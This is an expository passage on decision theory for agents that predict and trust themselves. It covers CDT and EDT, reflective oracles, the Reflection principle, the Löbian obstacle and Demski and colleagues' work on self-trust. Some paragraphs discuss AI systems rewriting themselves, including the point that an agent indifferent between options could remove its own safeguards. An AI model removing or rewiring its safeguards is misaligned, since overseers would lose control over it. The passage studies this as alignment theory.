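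When an agent makes a series of choices, EDT can also take two forms. The agent can treat only its next action as evidence, or its whole plan. Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a version of the smoking lesion problem, in which a parasite makes people both ill and fond of cats. The agent can first pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it. It may later meet a kitten and have to decide whether to pet it. If the agent treats its whole plan as evidence, it notes that it wouldn't pet a kitten, concludes that it is probably healthy, and doesn't see the doctor. This is a strange reason to skip the test, because the agent may never meet a kitten. If it treats only its next action as evidence, it can't yet conclude that it is probably healthy, so it sees the doctor.

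CDT has only one form, because setting an action from outside gives no evidence about the hidden state, whether the action comes now or later. A causal agent can still use a forecast of its later choices. Suppose that before Newcomb's predictor makes its forecast, the agent can pay $300,000 to sign a contract that fines it $2,000 for taking both boxes. The agent knows that without the contract it would take both and probably leave with $1,000. With the contract, the fine would exceed the contents of the second box, so the agent would take one box. The predictor would foresee this, and the agent would probably leave with $700,000. It therefore signs, although it wouldn't if the forecast had already been made. An evidential agent doesn't need the contract, because it expects to take one box anyway.

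### What the agents learn to do together

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes the long-run behavior of embedded agents by extending Kalai and Lehrer's subjective equilibrium. In a subjective equilibrium, each agent does what is best according to its own beliefs, and nothing that happens contradicts those beliefs. Unlike players in a Nash equilibrium, the agents may be wrong about what would happen if they acted differently. In the paper's version, the subjective embedded equilibrium, an agent's beliefs may also link its own act with what the others do at the same moment. In an embedded equilibrium, the agents' behavior is also optimal given how similar they really are.

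The main result applies to infinitely repeated games in which every agent knows its own payoffs and sees the others' actions in each round. Suppose each agent's prior gives some weight to the true universe, including its own policy, and leaves every action possible. If each agent also chooses the policy it believes is best, their behavior approaches a subjective embedded equilibrium. It approaches an embedded equilibrium only under additional conditions. When agents see different things, their private histories act like private signals, and their behavior approaches a correlated version of the subjective equilibrium.

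This result doesn't guarantee that copies will cooperate, even in the long run. Two copies that have cooperated for a thousand rounds will continue to cooperate if each thinks that the other would defect in any round in which it defected itself. Two copies that have defected for a thousand rounds will likewise continue to defect if each thinks that it would be alone in cooperating. Neither pair tests its belief, because that would mean doing something that each copy expects to be worse. The pattern that copies settle into can therefore depend on their priors.

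Rewards can cause a similar problem when an agent has to learn them. An agent might believe that any change in its behavior would be catastrophic, and so never discover that a change would be harmless. For agents with separate beliefs, Wyeth and colleagues use Thompson sampling: from time to time, the agent picks an environment at random, according to its credences, and acts for a while as though that environment were the true one. With enough of this exploration, the probability that each agent's policy is close to a best response approaches 1 in any computable game, even if the agents don't know at first that there are other players. Exploring lets the agents test their beliefs, but one experiment could be fatal, as with Garrabrant's agent that might shut itself off.

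### Current AI systems

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* criticizes the usual way of training agents based on language models. Developers train a model to predict text, then train it further with reinforcement learning, which makes the agent repeat what earned rewards in the past. This works poorly when other agents are also learning, because their behavior changes. The paper suggests that agents should use their predictive models to anticipate these changes. It also describes embedded Bayesian agents as a good theoretical model of today's systems, since a model trained on records of actions and observations learns to predict both.

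The comparison is reasonable for the form of the predictions, and agents that run on the same base model are a plausible real example of similar agents. But two such agents may have different instructions and information, so experiments would have to measure how often they make the same choice. The convergence theorem applies to a system that predicts its own actions only if those predictions come from something close to Bayesian updating, with a prior that includes the system's actual behavior. The system's choices must also follow from its predictions in the way the theorem requires.

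### A shared oracle and unlimited computation

The multi-agent results assume that all the agents consult the same reflective oracle. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical but find it hard to justify for human players. They suggest, more speculatively, that it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind.

The example of the two friends who have lost each other in a town shows why the assumption matters. It is consistent for both to go to the station or for both to go to the market. One reflective oracle might predict that programs like them will go to the station, and another might predict the market. Each oracle would be right about a pair of friends who both used it. But if the friends used different oracles, one would wait at the station and the other at the market. A shared oracle helps coordinate the players by giving them the same answer to a question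 that the rules of the game leave open.

The oracle also helps players to randomize. In matching pennies, a player has reason to show either side only if both have exactly the same value for her. Dean Foster and Peyton Young proved in 2001 that if we change the payoffs by tiny random amounts, such ties almost never occur, and rational players fail to learn to predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their players consider only a countable list of possibilities, which excludes arbitrary changes of this kind, and that the oracle can shift the players' beliefs enough to make the two sides exactly equal in value. The reply is correct, but real payoffs vary slightly all the time, and real people have no oracle to adjust their beliefs to compensate.

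Sharing an oracle is less of a problem for an agent that only wants to predict itself, since it can use one oracle for its beliefs about both itself and its environment. The environment doesn't have to consult the oracle, as long as the agent considers that environment possible.

Computation is a problem for every agent of this kind. Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settle on the oracle's answers. But the program generally can't determine when they have settled. An agent with a deadline must therefore act on its latest guess, and the theorems don't establish how good that guess will be. People must also stop reasoning about one another at some point, and Wyeth and colleagues offer reflective oracles as one possible model of how such reasoning ends.

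Even an agent with unlimited computation may not do what it plans. Everitt and colleagues point out that the environment contains the agent and can therefore alter its program, causing it to take actions it never planned. Their agents always follow a definite policy, but each agent's model of itself must give every other action a nonzero probability. This is partly to avoid dividing by zero, but it is also realistic for a machine that other people can modify, because its program may change before it finishes carrying out a plan.

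## Trusting a future self whose choices cannot be predicted

An agent that expects to go on learning can't predict all its later choices, because they will depend on things it doesn't know yet. It can still ask whether those choices are likely to be good. Someone who waits to pick a hotel until she has read the reviews doesn't know which one she will pick, but she expects to choose better than she would now.

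### The reflection principle

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a rule for this kind of trust, which he called Reflection, in *Belief and the Will* (1984). On the supposition that her credence in a statement A will be x at some later time, an agent's credence in A should now be x:

P(A | my later credence in A is x) = x.

Suppose a woman is planning a picnic for Saturday. She thinks Friday's forecast is equally likely to leave her with a credence of 0.8 or 0.2 in rain. If she obeys Reflection, her current credence in rain is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. Briggs writes in *Distorted Reflection* that such agents treat their future selves as experts. If her credence were only 0.3, she would expect the forecast to raise it on average, and it would be odd not to raise it now.

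A betting argument also supports the principle. Suppose a woman is certain this afternoon that by midnight her credence in some statement will have risen from 0.1 to 0.9. A bookmaker can pay her $1 now for a ticket that pays $10 if the statement is true, then sell her an identical ticket at midnight for $9. The two tickets cancel out, so she loses $8 whether the statement is true or false.

### Drink, forgetting and lost time

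But suppose the statement is that she will pass a breath test at midnight. She is going to a party, and she knows that after five drinks she always feels fit to drive. Reflection requires her to be 90% confident this afternoon that she will pass. She should instead keep her credence at 10% and leave her car keys at home. David Christensen gave a similar example in 1991, about a drug that convinces people they can fly.

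Forgetting causes the same trouble even when judgement isn't distorted. William Talbott pointed out that a person eating spaghetti tonight can be sure that she is, and sure that she won't remember it in a year. If she eats spaghetti about one night in ten, her credence a year from now that she had it tonight will be about 0.1, but that gives her no reason to doubt it now.

The bookmaker can still take money from both people, but it is hard to see why this makes their present credences irrational. Christensen noted that a bookmaker can also profit from a married couple who disagree about the odds, by buying from one and selling to the other, though each may be reasonable. However, philosophers use the same kind of argument to defend conditionalization, the standard rule for revising credences, and Briggs explains that its failure for Reflection would cast doubt on that defense too. Briggs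 answers that some sure losses reveal incoherent beliefs, while others, like the partygoer's, reveal only self-doubt.

One reply to the counterexamples is to restrict Reflection to agents who are certain that they will learn only truths, forget nothing and revise their credences by conditionalization. For these agents, Reflection follows from the ordinary rules of probability. If the woman planning the picnic will have a credence of 0.8 in rain exactly when rain is forecast, then supposing that she will have this credence amounts to supposing that rain is forecast, and her credence in rain on that supposition is already 0.8.

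Briggs also offers a more general principle for agents who expect their judgement to be distorted. Such an agent should subtract the expected distortion from her later credence, as she would correct a thermometer that reads too high. For the partygoer this gives 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1. The correction works only if she already has an independent estimate of how wrong she will be.

Van Fraassen (1995) observed that his critics' examples mostly resembled the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that the Sirens would affect his mind. He defended a wider version of the principle, on which a person's present opinion must lie within the range of opinions she thinks she may come to hold. This version also applies to people whose opinions aren't precise numbers. The partygoer still violates it, if what she thinks at midnight counts as her opinion. His defence depends on treating an opinion as partly a commitment,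 so that a person who holds one also endorses the way she will revise it. The partygoer can refuse to endorse whatever five drinks make her think, but then she can't use the principle to decide which later states to trust.

Sleeping Beauty is a harder case for the restricted principle. Experimenters put her to sleep on Sunday, wake her on Monday, and put her back to sleep with a drug that makes her forget having woken. They then toss a fair coin and wake her again on Tuesday only if it lands tails. Adam Elga argued that when she wakes, not knowing which day it is, her credence in heads should be 1/3. Monton (2002) notes that this answer violates Reflection, since on Sunday her credence is 1/2. Yet on Monday she hasn't taken the drug, and her judgement is fine, though she has lost track of the time. Either Elga is wrong, as people who answer 1/2 believe, or the restricted principle has to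 exclude agents who may not know what day it is.

### Approving a successor without predicting it

A program faces a similar question when it can rewrite itself or build a successor. If it could predict everything the successor would do, it could check each act, but it would then gain little from building something more intelligent than itself. A programmer whose chess program beats her can't predict its moves, or she could play as well as it does, but she can still have good reason to expect it to win.

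*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) adopts what it calls the Vingean Principle from earlier work by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff. Under this principle, a theory of trust must allow an agent to trust another agent whose actions it can't predict. The first agent has to base its trust on more abstract reasoning about what the other is like. Demski and Garrabrant describe the balance of power between an agent and the successor it builds as uneven in both directions. The first agent decides what to build, but the successor is much more intelligent, so the first agent can't rely on catching the successor's mistakes.

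The reflective oracles that helped agents learn to predict themselves don't solve this problem. *Seeking Collaborators* (Demski, 2024) compares them to prophecy, and it is easy to trust someone when you can foresee everything they will do.

### The Löbian obstacle

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents that rely on proof. Suppose an agent takes an action only if it has proved, in some formal theory T, that the action is safe. It is deciding whether to build a faster successor that uses the same theory and rule.

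1. By reading the successor's code, the agent can prove that the successor will do an act only if T proves that the act is safe.
2. To conclude that the successor's acts will be safe, the agent also needs the statement "if T proves that an act is safe, then it is safe".
3. The agent has to prove this statement in T itself, so T would have to prove that its own proofs about safety are reliable.

Löb's theorem implies that T cannot prove "if T proves P, then P is true" for every statement P unless T is inconsistent. If T could prove it for every P, it could prove it for "0 = 1", and by the theorem T would then prove that 0 = 1. An inconsistent theory proves every statement, including that every act is safe.

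Limiting the claim to statements about safety doesn't help. If T could prove "if T proves that act b is safe, then b is safe" for every act b, then by the same theorem it would prove that every act is safe, including the dangerous ones. For any particular act, T can prove this conditional only if it can already prove that the act is safe, so the agent still has to check its successor's acts one at a time.

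An agent with a stronger theory can approve a successor with a weaker one. Let T+1 be T with the added axiom that whatever T proves is true, let T+2 add the same axiom about T+1, and so on. An agent that uses T+3 can approve a successor that uses T+2, which can approve one that uses T+1, which can approve one that uses T. But the agent that uses T can't approve another that uses T. So each generation has to reason with a weaker theory than the one before, which is the opposite of what self-improvement is meant to achieve.

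Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call agents "tiling" if they approve the construction of agents much like themselves, in a pattern that can repeat forever. They show that such agents are possible. One of their constructions uses an infinite sequence of theories, each of which proves that the next is reliable if a certain condition holds. If ordinary mathematics is consistent, the condition holds at every step, but the theories can't prove that it always will, and this limitation keeps them from contradiction. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff acknowledge that such constructions only partly address the underlying puzzle, and that they found no satisfactory rule for agents that reason with probabilities.

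Stuart Armstrong noted in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't carry over to probabilistic reasoning. An agent can be 99% confident that its successor's conclusions are true without claiming to have proved them. Demski now prefers the probabilistic approach. He writes in *Seeking Collaborators* that he has lost interest in the Löbian one, partly because probabilistic results need "much less suspicious-looking solutions".

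### Self-trust in logical inductors

Garrabrant and colleagues proved a version of Reflection for logical inductors, the market-like algorithms that give probabilities to mathematical statements. Let P_now be the algorithm's probabilities today, and P_later its probabilities on some later day that it can identify in advance. For a statement φ and a threshold p, the self-trust property is roughly

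P_now(φ and P_later(φ) > p) ≳ p × P_now(P_later(φ) > p).

The sign ≳ means that the left side may fall short of the right, but the shortfall shrinks towards zero as the algorithm runs. Dividing both sides by the last probability shows that, conditional on later giving φ a probability above p, the algorithm now gives φ a probability of at least about p.

Suppose φ is the statement that a certain distant digit of π is a 7. Today the algorithm gives φ a probability of 0.1. It may expect to compute the digit by next month but be unable to predict the result. Its current probability for φ, conditional on its probability next month being above 0.99, is nevertheless about 0.99.

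The argument for this resembles the bookmaker's trick on the partygoer. If today's prices were predictably lower than next month's, a trader could repeatedly buy now and sell later at a profit, and a logical inductor doesn't allow unlimited profits of this kind. The exact theorem uses a slightly blurred threshold because a sharp one would cause trouble with statements like "next month my probability for this statement will be below 0.5".

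P_later stands for what the algorithm would output if it ran correctly, so no drug or drink can interfere with it. The theorem doesn't cover a real machine that someone had tampered with, which might give different figures. It also doesn't guarantee that the algorithm trusts itself by any particular day.

The theorem is also about beliefs, not choices. Garrabrant describes an agent that takes the $5 every day. The agent relies on a logical inductor, so in the long run it trusts its later probabilities, but these include the false belief that taking the $10 would pay almost nothing. If it asks today whether its later self will choose well, it will rely on that belief and approve of taking the $5.

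### Why good beliefs are not enough

Demski and colleagues define trust as follows: one agent trusts another if, given the opportunity, it wouldn't prefer to modify the other. They want to know when an agent will trust its later self in this sense, because an AI system that doesn't might remove its own safeguards.

In Vladimir Nesov's counterfactual mugging problem, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, being disposed to pay is worth 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses the agent $10, and both EDT and CDT recommend refusing.

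An agent that follows either theory would therefore want to rewire itself before the toss so that it would pay. It doesn't trust its later self to choose, even though both want money and the later self will have more accurate beliefs because it will know how the coin landed.

Wei Dai's updateless decision theory avoids this conflict. The agent chooses the response it would have wanted to commit to before it learned anything, so it pays the $10. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* describes this as deciding in advance whether to let an action depend on a piece of information, which is different from being afraid to learn it.

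In UDT 1.1, the later of the theory's two versions, the agent chooses its whole policy in a single calculation. Demski and colleagues assume that payoffs depend only on how the agent behaves, not on how it produces that behavior. Any policy that involves rewiring the agent then does exactly as well as one that produces the same behavior without rewiring, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewire itself. They find this unsatisfying because the agent has settled everything at the start and has no later choice to trust.

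### The argument of *Understanding Trust*

In the original version, UDT 1.0, the agent chooses each response separately and may not know what its other responses will be. The main theorem is that this agent won't strictly prefer to modify itself either, under five assumptions:

- Each modification changes a single response to some other observation, and can't force a further modification.
- Modifying a later response is worth the same as only pretending to modify it, on the supposition that the agent would give that response anyway.
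- The agent is certain that it will choose whatever its decision rule ranks highest, though it may not know what that is.
- It is certain that the later response that looks best by itself also belongs to the best combination of responses.
- It expects "whichever later response belongs to the best combination" to be worth at least as much as any particular response it could name now.

Suppose that on Monday the agent could rewire itself to choose X on Friday. The proof then goes as follows:

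1. By the second assumption, rewiring is worth the same as pretending to rewire when the agent is going to choose X on Friday anyway.
2. This can't be worth more than the best combination of a Monday act without rewiring and a Friday act.
3. By the fifth assumption, the agent expects to do at least as well if it takes the best such Monday act and its Friday act is whichever one belongs to the best combination.
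4. By the fourth assumption, that Friday act is the one its rule will rank highest, and by the third, this is what it will do if left alone.
5. So some act that leaves the agent as it is must be worth at least as much as rewiring.

The agent relies on knowing what method it will use to choose on Friday and on expecting that method to work, and it doesn't predict the choice itself at any step.

The argument depends most on the fifth assumption, which the paper calls Faith in Joint Argmax. Suppose the agent assigns a value of 8 to choosing X on Friday and 5 to choosing Y, but is only 90% sure that its calculation on Friday will favor X. If it thinks Y would be worth 5 even if the calculation favored Y, then leaving the choice open is worth 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 5 = 7.7, and it would rather force itself to choose X. If it would instead take a calculation favoring Y as a sign that Y was really worth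 9, then leaving the choice open is worth 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 9 = 8.1, and it would rather do that. The assumption excludes the first attitude, which resembles Jane's distrust of her own credences.

Demski and colleagues admit this is a lot to assume. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is, and call it "almost a violation of the Vingean Principle". Their proof also uses probabilities about the agent's own probabilities. A framework by Paul Christiano and others can handle these without contradiction, but no real computer could run it.

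The limit on modifications is also severe. The authors think they could relax it, but not completely. An agent that learns from experience can't learn whether a permanent change to all its later behavior was a good idea, because it never sees all the consequences. The theorem also shows only that the agent has no strict preference for modifying itself, so the agent may be indifferent. If keeping a safeguard and removing it were worth exactly the same to the agent, it could remove the safeguard without contradicting the theorem.

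### Starting from bad beliefs

An updateless agent cannot rely on logical induction for the realistic self-knowledge that the proof lacks, because the agent judges every act by its earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything. LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness* makes a related complaint, that updateless decision theory "in some senses, does not learn".

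Demski and colleagues would like an agent to use the results of its own thinking unless it has a good reason not to. They compare these results to practice tosses in a version of counterfactual mugging where the coin may be biased and the agent sees several tosses first. If h is the probability of heads, being disposed to pay is worth 100 × (1 − h) − 10 × h, which is positive when h is below 10/11. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after the tosses it actually saw, the agent should use those tosses to estimate h. If the predictor averages over all the tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore them and pay. Demski and colleagues suggest conditions that might produce the behavior they want, but they haven't proved that these conditions work.

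Later work has relaxed some of the assumptions. *Understanding Trust* treats modifications as a separate class of acts that always succeed. According to Demski's *Understanding Trust Project Update* (2026), a second paper, *Communication & Trust*, instead gives every act some chance of disrupting the agent's computation. Demski considers this an incremental improvement.

A draft called *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* replaces the fifth assumption with a weaker one, that the expected value of leaving the choice open falls short by at most ε. The agent can then expect to gain at most ε by modifying itself. In the example above, ε would be 0.3. The draft also claims that, under further conditions, this gap averages out to zero as the agent learns. Even if the proofs are correct, an average of zero allows occasional large gaps, and one large gap is enough for an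 agent to make a change it can't undo.

### Trust in place of prediction

An agent that trusts its later choice can leave a decision open without a credence that it will choose each option, because it knows that leaving the decision open is worth at least as much to it as the best act it could fix now. That knowledge is enough for the woman who is waiting for hotel reviews, as long as waiting is free. If she has to pay $20 to keep her booking flexible, she also needs to estimate how likely she is to change her mind and how much she would gain. If her sister wants to book a room in the same hotel today, the woman has to predict her own choice.

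Trusting your later judgement also isn't enough if you may not act on it. When the review is due, Professor Procrastinate will judge correctly that she should write it, but she won't. The partygoer has the opposite problem, since she may act on a mistaken judgement at midnight. *Understanding Trust* rules out the professor's problem with its third assumption, that the agent is certain it will follow its rule. The professor can't assume this, so she still needs to predict what she will do.

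Trust can fail to guide even an agent that always does what it thinks best. Demski and colleagues describe an agent that must press a red or a green button. Someone then erases its memory of the choice, tells it this is its second turn, and asks it to choose again. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If r is its credence that it presses red on the other turn, pressing red is worth 5r and pressing green is worth 10 × (1 − r), so it should press red whenever r is above 2/3.

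Knowing that it chooses sensibly on the other turn doesn't help the agent, because red is the sensible choice for an agent that expects to press red on the other turn. To decide what to press, it needs to predict which button it presses on that turn. An agent that follows UDT 1.1 chooses both responses together, so it presses green twice without having to predict either.
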